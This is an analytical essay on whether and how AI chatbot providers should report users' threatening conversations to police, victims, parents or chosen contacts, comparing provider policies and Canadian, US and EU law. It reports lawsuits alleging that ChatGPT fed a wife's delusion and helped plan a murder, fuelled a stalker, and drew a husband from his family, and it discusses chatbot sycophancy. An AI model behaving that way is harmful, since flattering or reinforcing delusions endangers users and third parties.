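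A provider's disclosure led to a Florida woman's arrest. According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), she wrote to Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them and reported them to the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary".

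Prosecutors charged the Florida woman with a felony under a state law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism, and the court set her arraignment for November 2. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, hers was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

Anthropic had good reason to make the report, since she had named a target and mentioned a weapon. It is less clear whether her words were a crime. The Florida statute requires the writer to send or post a threat in a way that lets another person view it. A paper diary kept in a drawer would not qualify. A prosecutor could argue that a chat does because Anthropic's staff can read it, in which case the safety review meant to prevent an attack would also help meet the statute's requirement. The US Supreme Court held in *Counterman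 v. Colorado* (2023) that a person who makes a threat must at least have recklessly ignored the risk that others would find it threatening. That would be hard to prove if she thought nobody would read the chat.

### When is a referral justified?

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Florida arrest to explain its test for proactive referral, in which a provider reports a conversation to the authorities without being asked. The test relies on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting. A patient expects her doctor to discuss a test result with a specialist, but not with her employer. Under this theory, telling the employer violates her privacy because it breaks those norms, even though the result is equally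 sensitive in both cases.

Contextual integrity describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. If any of these changes, the new flow needs to be justified. Cheon and colleagues divide a referral into five stages, so that justifying one stage does not justify the whole referral.

The Florida woman writes to Claude, and the company uses her words to generate a reply (conversation). Software then searches them for danger (detection), an employee reads them (review), and the police receive them, perhaps with her account details (referral). Prosecutors may later rely on them to punish her (subsequent use). The researchers want a separate justification for this last step because its purpose is to punish the writer rather than to prevent an attack.

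The researchers developed eight criteria by comparing chatbot conversations with confidential counselling, online posts and private messages. A referral that fails a "required" criterion cannot be justified. A "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published beforehand, and a "recommended" criterion adds protection but is not essential. Three of the researchers then applied the company criteria to 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

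| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited referrals to such harm |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company required one |
| A judgement based on facts, made by a person, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI stated that people decide; no company published the deciding facts |
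| Suitable recipient, with self-harm cases kept from the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI kept them from the police |
| Minimum necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft promised "limited information", which may exceed the minimum |
| Separate control over punishing a user for the conversation itself | Recommended, for governments | Not assessed |
| Notice of the rules in advance, and notice to the user after a referral | Advance notice required; later notice recommended | Only OpenAI described both its procedure and its criteria; no company promised later notice |

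The researchers would normally require a threat to be imminent, but they allow exceptions because a strict rule would miss someone who is buying weapons but has not chosen a date. A provider could refer a case without a clear target or date if the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, and a human reviewer has confirmed that the user intends to attack and has a realistic possibility of doing so. That seems right for public safety, but "realistic possibility" leaves the reviewer much of the discretion the criteria are supposed to limit.

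OpenAI's good results depend on which of its documents takes priority. Its April 2026 safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks of harm to others. Its US privacy policy, updated in September, still allows it to share data with governments to protect its rights and property, or when it decides that someone has broken its terms. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice because it is more specific. If the privacy policy took priority, no company would count as having limited its referrals to serious or imminent harm. OpenAI has little excuse for leaving this unclear, since it could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the privacy policy.

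A study of policies also cannot show what companies do, since a company could ignore its published rules. Anthropic's documents did not mention human review before a referral, yet according to the arrest report a human team reviewed the Florida messages. The three evaluators agreed on 41 of 48 final judgements, but they all used the same guidelines, so their agreement does not show that the guidelines are sound. The researchers also started from the assumption that companies should use conversations only to generate replies unless they can justify another use. This is a moral choice rather than a finding about what users expect.

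Cheon and colleagues' case for publishing clearer rules still holds despite these limits. People viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013. The researchers cite this as indirect evidence that vague referral rules may discourage people from confiding in chatbots. Clearer rules might teach a careful attacker what to leave out, but the researchers ask companies to publish which kinds of facts matter, not how their software works.

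### How OpenAI loosened its threshold

The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a police referral in June 2025. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that the company had since refined its criteria with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and would refer the same account under the newer criteria.

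In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It now writes that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The company's wording has changed from a threat to a risk, and from "may refer" to "notify". The new sentence also drops the words "serious physical", although the notice later mentions planned violence. These changes should catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but they will also catch more people who have no violent plans. Because the company changed the rule by itself, it could narrow it again if referrals became expensive or unpopular.

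In her letter, O'Leary attributes OpenAI's decision not to report the account in June 2025 to the company's own threshold, which weakens any argument that privacy law prevented a report. But the letter doesn't prove that the old threshold was careless, because people often improve a reasonable rule after a disaster.

### Telling someone other than the police

Police involvement can make things worse. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes critics of the policy OpenAI announced in 2025, who feared that armed officers would inflame a mental health crisis. Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would stop "swatters", who might pose as someone else and type threats to get armed police sent to that person's home. A provider might therefore prefer to contact someone the user knows. Whether this is safer depends on who that person is and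 what they learn.

A likely victim needs to know that someone may be planning to hurt her, how soon, and which police force to call. She usually does not need the transcript, which may contain months of unrelated confessions and private facts about other people. The police can often deliver the warning, and they can check whether the danger is real. But officers sometimes arrive late or do nothing, so the law should at least permit a provider to warn an identified target directly when the police cannot reach her in time. The Stored Communications Act, if it applies, gives providers no clear way to do that.

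Even a careful warning could go wrong. In a lawsuit reported by Law360, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusion that he was abusive, then helped her plan his murder. A reviewer who saw only her early messages could not have known whether she was deluded or describing real abuse. Calling the husband might have saved a victim, or it might have told an abuser that his wife was afraid of him and asking for help. The early messages therefore justified careful replies, perhaps with advice on reaching a domestic violence service, but no disclosure. Her later questions about poison would have justified calling the police, who could speak to each spouse separately.

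If a spouse is in no physical danger, the provider should tell them nothing about the user's conversations, because an abusive spouse could learn that the user is planning to leave.

Parents of a young user have a better claim to know, although a parent can also be the danger. OpenAI's alerts to parents contain only the information needed to help keep the teenager safe. Meta introduced a similar alert in July 2026 for teenagers who talk to its chatbot about hurting themselves. According to Cheon and colleagues, Meta says that people will check every flagged chat and that it will alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Alerting parents in ambiguous cases makes sense when the worst result of a mistake is an awkward conversation at home. It could be dangerous if the chat is about a father's violence and the father receives the alert. Before sending an alert, reviewers should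 check whether the chat describes violence by a parent and, if it does, contact a child protection agency instead.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature solves much of the consent problem because an adult user chooses the recipient in advance. ChatGPT also tells the user that it may notify the contact before any disclosure happens, and no company promises such notice before a police referral. OpenAI tries to finish its human review within an hour.

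The feature covers only self-harm, but OpenAI could offer users a separate option for danger to others. A man who knows he becomes paranoid when he stops taking his medication might want OpenAI to tell his brother about a threat before it tells the police. The brother would have to agree to this specifically, because someone who has promised to help with depression may not be ready to deal with a threat of murder.

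Users may not always choose their contacts freely, since a controlling husband can make his wife nominate him. OpenAI should let users remove a contact without notifying that person, and reviewers should not send a notice to anyone whom the user has described as violent or has threatened to hurt. In the delusion case, the daughter might have nominated her father before she began to suspect him. If a notice told him only that she needs support, he could go into her room without knowing that she thinks he is poisoning her.

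### Measures that disclose nothing

A provider can reduce danger without telling anyone what a user wrote. The mildest way is to change the chatbot's replies so that they neither endorse nor dismiss a suspicion the chatbot cannot check. This does little harm to a user who poses no danger, so the provider can act on weak evidence, even though software wrongly flags many people.

A pause affects the user more. It can stop him from getting help with a plan, and OpenAI lets people appeal its enforcement decisions. But the chatbot may be the only one urging him to see a doctor, and the provider will have less information if he moves to another service. A pause can also fail, as a ban did when the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account. Pausing is a reasonable response to misuse, but a provider that considers a threat credible should not do it instead of calling the police.

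Relatives and other people at risk can also report concerns to the provider. Their reports can be more valuable than another software filter because these people know things that do not appear in the chats, such as an earlier assault, a recent arrest or a court order to stay away. A specific report also identifies one user among hundreds of millions, which makes human review much more likely to find real danger.

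Jane Doe, the Californian woman whose former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her, says she tried this and OpenAI failed her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025, and an employee restored it the next day. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that she alleges his chats included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of specific targets. After the account was restored, he sent OpenAI urgent, disorganised messages and copied her on them.

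Doe submitted an abuse report to OpenAI that November. OpenAI replied that the report was "extremely serious and troubling" but never followed up, according to Dupré in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*. In January 2026 police arrested her alleged stalker, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, but he was released from a mental health facility after what the complaint calls a procedural failure by the state. He had also used ChatGPT to encode a death threat to her family, according to the filing quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

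Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, "when it was first informed of the situation". That is hard to reconcile with a report in November, unless by "the situation" the company means the litigation or the man's release. Doe sued on April 9. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give the chat logs to her lawyers. His emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI had owed her a duty.

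In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), her lawyers had asked for more, including notice to the police and to other potential victims named in his chats. Dupré reports that she wanted the transcripts for "basic information she needs to protect herself". Her request is strong because the police have already arrested her stalker, but it would be dangerous for a provider to grant such requests by email, because a stalker could pose as the victim and ask for a woman's conversations about where she is hiding. A judge can check the evidence and limit who sees the logs, as Kahn did by sending them to Doe's lawyers.

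A good reporting channel would therefore collect information without disclosing anything private. The provider should acknowledge every report in the same words, whether or not the person reported has an account, so that nobody can use the channel to find out who uses the chatbot. It should ask for evidence such as threatening messages or a protective order, give the sender a date by which a person will have read the report, and explain how to reach the police in the meantime. It should not tell the user who complained.

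Some reports would still be malicious. A jealous husband might claim that his wife is dangerous to get her account closed. A report should therefore lead only to a review of recent conversations for signs of danger, and the provider should need confirmation before restricting or reporting anyone. The review would reduce the user's privacy somewhat, but the provider can limit this by having one trained employee read the relevant messages and recording who opened them.

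Even that review needs clear rules. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven, but it shows why users may consider human review itself a disclosure, even if nothing is reported to the police.

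### Matching the response to the evidence

The more a measure exposes a user, the stronger the evidence for it should be. The ranking below is based on both how much another person learns and what that person can do with the information. A provider need not try the steps in order. If a man writes that he is driving to his former girlfriend's house with a gun, the provider should not start by making the chatbot gentler and giving him a week to calm down.

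| Measure, from least to most intrusive | Who learns what | Evidence that should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer replies | Nobody | Software detects signs of delusion, fixation or violent intent |
| Human review | A trained employee reads the relevant messages | A serious software flag, or a specific report from someone who may be at risk |
| Pausing or closing the account | The user learns that the provider has acted | A reviewer confirms a threat, targeted harassment or repeated attempts to get help with violence |
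| Notice to a chosen contact | The contact learns of a safety concern, without a transcript | A reviewer finds a serious risk, the user agreed to this use, and the contact is neither the target nor a suspected abuser |
| Notice to a young user's parent | The parent learns what is needed to keep the child safe | A reviewer finds a serious risk and no sign that the parent is the danger |
| Direct warning to a likely victim | The victim learns of the threat and how to get help | A credible threat of serious violence against an identified person, if the law allows the warning and the police cannot deliver it in time |
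| Referral to the police | Officers learn the user's identity and read the relevant exchanges | A reviewer finds a credible threat of serious violence that is imminent or backed by concrete preparation |
| Telling a spouse about an attachment or a plan to leave | The spouse learns private thoughts | None is sufficient |

The police rank below the victim here because they can arrest the user, although a provider will usually contact the police first. The provider should give them the chatbot's side of the relevant exchanges as well as the user's. Leaving it out discloses less text but makes the user's messages easier to misread, because an officer cannot tell whether the user raised the idea of violence, answered a leading question or was writing a story.

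In the violence case, the employee had read enough to justify calling the police, unless the context showed that the man was making it up. In the delusion case, the evidence before the stabbing justified safer replies but not disclosure. If the father had noticed his daughter's suspicions and written to the provider, an employee would have had a reason to read the conversations.

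## Whether courts or legislatures should set the duty

No court or legislature appears to have decided when a chatbot provider must warn a victim or call the police about a user. A judge could make that rule in a case like the Tumbler Ridge suits, or a legislature could write it in advance. California's courts created a similar duty for therapists in the 1970s, and the state's legislature rewrote it in 1985.

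Lawsuits are good at uncovering facts. The Tumbler Ridge families' lawyers can demand internal messages and testimony, so they may find out whether OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police. The "reasonable care" standard is also flexible enough to cover chatbot features that legislators don't know about, and a court can make a provider compensate the people it injured.

Courts see an unusual sample of users. People sue because an attack happened, so the judge and jury study someone who turned out to be dangerous. If they decide that the provider should have reported him, providers following that rule will also send police to harmless people who wrote similar things, and none of those people has a lawyer in the courtroom. A legislature can hear from privacy regulators and the police before it chooses a threshold. It can also make every provider publish how many users it reports,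 or shield from lawsuits any provider that follows a set procedure.

But legislators can be slow and, like courts, they tend to act after a disaster. Canada's response to Tumbler Ridge shows both the advantages and the drawbacks of letting them set the duty.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) in June, four months after the shooting. The bill would regulate large social media services and large, publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy. This definition includes general assistants like ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The government could also add smaller services that pose a significant risk of harm. One of the bill's stated purposes is to reduce harm to chatbot users "and other persons".

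Providers would satisfy a "duty to act responsibly" by meeting a list of specific requirements, although the phrase sounds like the duty of care in negligence. Under one requirement, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct him to a suitable crisis service where he can reach a human being at that moment. The same rule applies to suicide and self-harm. In the violence case, the chatbot would have had to do this as soon as the man described his plan. That might have calmed him, but nobody would have had to tell his former girlfriend.

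The provider must also take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot encourages violence or uses "manipulative engagement techniques" that build an emotional attachment in a way that may lead the user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality. Neither California's nor New York's companion-chatbot law has an equivalent requirement. The requirement might force a provider to change the design that drew the husband in the marriage case away from his family, although his wife would get no money.

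The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, quoted in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), thinks Ottawa must do more about sycophancy because it can be dangerous for people with delusions. The bill does leave a gap here, since a chatbot can tell a woman that her father is poisoning her without encouraging violence or attachment to itself. But the bill would let its new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, add other harmful behaviours by regulation, and sycophancy would be an obvious candidate.

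The bill requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a provider "should notify" the RCMP, what information to send and how, but it does not oblige providers to call the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because it requires neither imminent danger nor firm evidence. The Commission must first consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner, and must give the Privacy Commissioner its reasons if it rejects a recommendation.

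British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but objected that it lacks a requirement to report violent content to the police (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then said that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that he might have meant either Bill C-34 or a separate law.

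The bill postpones Sharma's question. The minister must order a review within three years after the relevant section takes effect, and the resulting report must recommend whether to make notification compulsory. Parliament might not see that recommendation until 2030 or later. The delay is easier to defend if it produces useful evidence, and the bill would produce some. Each provider would have to file a "digital safety plan" giving its criteria for notifying the police, the number of notifications and the agencies it notified. But providers would not have to report how many threatening conversations their software flagged or their reviewers dismissed. Without those numbers, Parliament could not tell how often providers are right, so the Commission should use its power to demand more information.

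Voluntary guidelines could still influence the courts. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Saskatchewan Wheat Pool* (1983) that breaking a statute does not by itself entitle a victim to damages, but can be evidence of negligence. A family could similarly argue that a careful provider would have followed the Commission's guidelines. The provider would reply that Parliament chose not to make them binding.

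The bill does not require providers to search for harmful content, but in practice the emergency rule would require them to scan for threats, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a threat unless some software recognises it. No employee would have to read what the software found. A company that wanted to avoid difficult decisions about involving the police could have the chatbot give a crisis number and do nothing more.

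The Commission could order a provider to comply and fine it up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Defying an order could cost up to C$20 million or 5%. A provider that can prove it took all reasonable care would not be liable. The fines would go to the government, and the bill gives victims no right to sue. The provider would have to give users a reporting tool but would not have to open it to anyone else. A worried relative could still write to the Commission about a chatbot's behaviour.

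One clause might hinder a lawsuit. If a provider has promised a user confidentiality, chats it submits to the Commission would be inadmissible in most court proceedings unless the Commission discloses them. A judge would probably apply this only to the Commission's copies and let a victim obtain the originals from the provider, but the wording does not make that clear.

By December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. The bill is broad, and the committee has mainly disputed a social media ban for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, so reports to the police may get little scrutiny. The government expects to need about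 18 months to set up the regulator if the bill passes.

### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

American states have mostly tried to keep users from harming themselves. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, bars providers from operating a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The chatbot must disclose that it is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and minors get extra protections. *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a proposed addition to this law, treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots. SB 243 has no rule about users who threaten other people.

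The right to sue extends beyond the users the statute protects. Anyone who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" may sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a provider had no suicide protocol and a suicidal user drove his car into oncoming traffic, a driver he hit could argue that the violation injured her. The father in the delusion case could not make that argument, because his daughter never mentioned suicide, so a protocol would have changed nothing.

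The statute would not help him much in a negligence suit either. In California, violating a statute creates a presumption of negligence, but only if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered and to protect the class of people he belongs to. A court would be unlikely to find that a suicide protocol is meant to protect a user's father from a knife attack.

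New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and victims cannot sue under it. An earlier New York bill, A6767, would also have required a protocol for possible physical or financial harm to others, but the enacted law does not. Peart and colleagues criticise both states' laws for missing distress that emerges indirectly and gradually, which is how the daughter's delusion developed.

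California's AB 1988, which the committee analysed in April 2026, would extend the rules to third parties. It would require providers to detect "credible crisis expressions", statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The software would have to consider context, not just keywords. After the first such statement, the chatbot would warn the user and direct them to human help, including a national suicide and crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the statement in context, chosen a response and recorded the reasons.

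AB 1988 lets the moderator close the account or notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities", but does not require either. The moderator follows a policy that the provider writes. In the violence case, the provider had already read the conversation and closed the account. If its policy allowed that, it would have complied with the bill almost completely without making the former girlfriend any safer.

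Even so, the bill would remove much of providers' incentive to read fewer conversations. Judges cannot easily remove that incentive. Every provider would have to review repeated threats, so a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage. The moderator's written reasons would give victims evidence that the provider knew about the danger. Because the bill expressly covers harm to others, a victim would also have a better argument that the legislature meant to protect people like her.

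The drawback is that software would have to monitor every user, and a stranger would read the conversation of an angry person who writes "I could kill him" twice in three days. The bill's 72-hour limit also means that a man who mentions a plan to hurt someone every fourth day would get repeated warnings but never a human review.

A monitoring law could also raise a constitutional problem. American courts usually treat a company's search of its own service as private, so the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches do not apply. If a state orders the search, a defendant can argue that the company acted for the government and that the court should exclude what it found. This is one reason federal law does not require providers to search for child sexual abuse material. A monitoring law could therefore help prevent some attacks while making it harder to prosecute the people who planned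 them.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards to broad restrictions. Conflicting laws would be a particular problem for threats. If one state required a provider to report a threat and another prohibited it, the provider would have to work out where the user was before acting, perhaps while he was on his way to his victim. Leaving the matter to judges would not avoid the patchwork, as the states' different rules for therapists show.

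### The European Union

European law offers third parties two routes, neither of which involves a duty to warn. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, "another person" or a group. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

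"Another person" covers the father who is stabbed, and possibly the wife in the marriage case. Under the Act's preamble, significant harm includes serious effects on psychological health and financial interests, and she has suffered both kinds of loss. But she would have to show that the chatbot manipulated her husband. If it only agreed with him about a marriage he already disliked, it did not seriously impair his ability to decide.

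It is also uncertain whether sycophancy is a "purposefully manipulative" technique. Developers reward a model for answers that people like, so it learns to flatter. A provider would say it had no such purpose. But the Act does not require an intention to cause harm, and the effect on the person's behaviour is enough. The European Commission also recognises in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. A provider that tested for the problem and tried to fix it would still have a much better defence than one that ignored it.

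Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the ban. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, so the wife would not need her husband's cooperation. The Act does not give her damages. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier.

The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a question that OpenAI is still contesting in California. Any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product may claim compensation, whether or not they used it, without having to prove carelessness.

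The directive covers death, personal injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under its preamble, psychological damage must affect the victim's general state of health and be such that it could require therapy or medical treatment. Grief, loneliness and anger at a spouse do not qualify. A diagnosed depression might, which would give the wife a better chance of a claim than she has under American law. She would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect, rather than the end of an unhappy marriage, made her ill. A court might also decide that product safety law covers harm to health from dangerous products but not from a spouse's decision to leave. Losing her husband's income would not be enough by itself, because financial loss is compensated only when it results from one of the recognised kinds of damage.

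The father in the delusion case has a much better claim. Under the directive, another person's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability to the victim. The provider therefore could not reduce his compensation because his daughter carried out the knife attack, but it could deny that the chatbot contributed to the attack.

He would also get help with evidence. Once he presented facts that made his claim plausible, a court could order the provider to disclose relevant material. The court would presume that the product was defective if the provider refused, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage he suffered. The AI Act offers no damages, but a lawyer could argue that its ban on manipulation is such a rule and so use it to win his product liability claim.

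The provider's best answer is probably that the directive excludes information. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the paper. The court was applying the previous directive, but the new one keeps the distinction in its preamble. A provider will compare its chatbot's statements to the horseradish advice. The father will reply that a newspaper does not generate its advice with software, and that his complaint is about how the software behaves with any frightened user. No court has yet had to decide between these arguments under the new directive.

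A victim like the former girlfriend gets little help from either law, because the chatbot neither manipulated her attacker nor malfunctioned. British law does not yet fill the gap. Peart and colleagues note that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the definitions in the UK's Online Safety Act.

### Safe harbours and the division of labour

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows specified steps. Its design affects which users a provider reports. Suppose a provider expects to pay $10 million if a user it failed to report attacks someone, and its software has flagged a user with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. Not reporting him has an expected cost of $10,000. If the law gives the provider immunity for any report it makes, reporting him takes only a few minutes of an employee's time, so the provider has an incentive to report him even though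 he is almost certainly harmless.

The protection therefore needs to cover reasonable decisions to report and reasonable decisions not to, as New York's does for clinicians. A provider would qualify only if a trained person had read the relevant messages within a fixed time, applied published criteria and recorded the reasons for the decision. It would lose the protection if it ignored serious flags, sent the police more information than they needed or knowingly left out the chatbot's replies. Legislators would also have to require providers to review serious flags.

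A safe harbour for companies that follow a reporting procedure should not extend to what the chatbot itself says. A company that correctly decides not to call the police about a deluded user may still have sold a product that made the delusion worse. If the safe harbour also defeated the claim about the product, the father would lose his best claim because of a rule designed for reporting decisions.

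Legislatures are therefore better suited than courts to write a duty to report. That duty needs an estimate of the false alarm rate, privacy limits and a procedure that staff can follow at any hour, and a verdict about one attacker provides none of these. In the United States, only Congress can settle whether the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to warn a victim directly. Courts are better suited to decide claims that a chatbot's own answers helped cause an injury. They already apply negligence and product liability law to other dangerous conduct, and they can examine a whole conversation instead of predicting which answers will be harmful.

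Courts and legislatures can each act without waiting for the other. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that lawsuits show companies there is a "price to pay" for missing safeguards and put pressure on lawmakers. If a court rules first on whether providers must report threats, it could limit its ruling to credible threats that employees had read, and leave monitoring and safe harbours to legislators.

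| Rule | Protected persons | Trigger | Required act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users at risk of suicide or self-harm; minors | Operating a companion chatbot; suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Prevention protocol, crisis referral, disclosure that it is AI | Anyone injured by a violation may sue |
| New York's companion law | Users at risk of suicide or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Reasonable detection efforts and crisis referral | Penalties sought by the attorney general |
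| California, AB 1988 (as proposed in April 2026) | Users and people they may harm | Credible intent or desire to harm oneself or others | Warning; after a second statement within 72 hours, a pause and human review | Anyone injured by a violation may sue |
| Canada, Bill C-34: emergencies (proposed) | Users and people they may harm | Intention to kill or seriously injure oneself or another, or other self-harm | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to a human crisis service | Orders and fines; no right to sue |
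| Canada, Bill C-34: police (proposed) | People a user may kill or seriously injure | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk | None; guidelines on when to notify the RCMP | None for failing to notify; the bill requires a later review |
| EU AI Act | The manipulated person, another person or a group | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Keep the system off the market and out of use | Complaints to regulators and fines; no damages |
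| EU Product Liability Directive | Any natural person who suffers recognised damage | A defective product causes death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological damage, among other losses | No set procedure; the product must be as safe as people are entitled to expect | Compensation without proof of carelessness |
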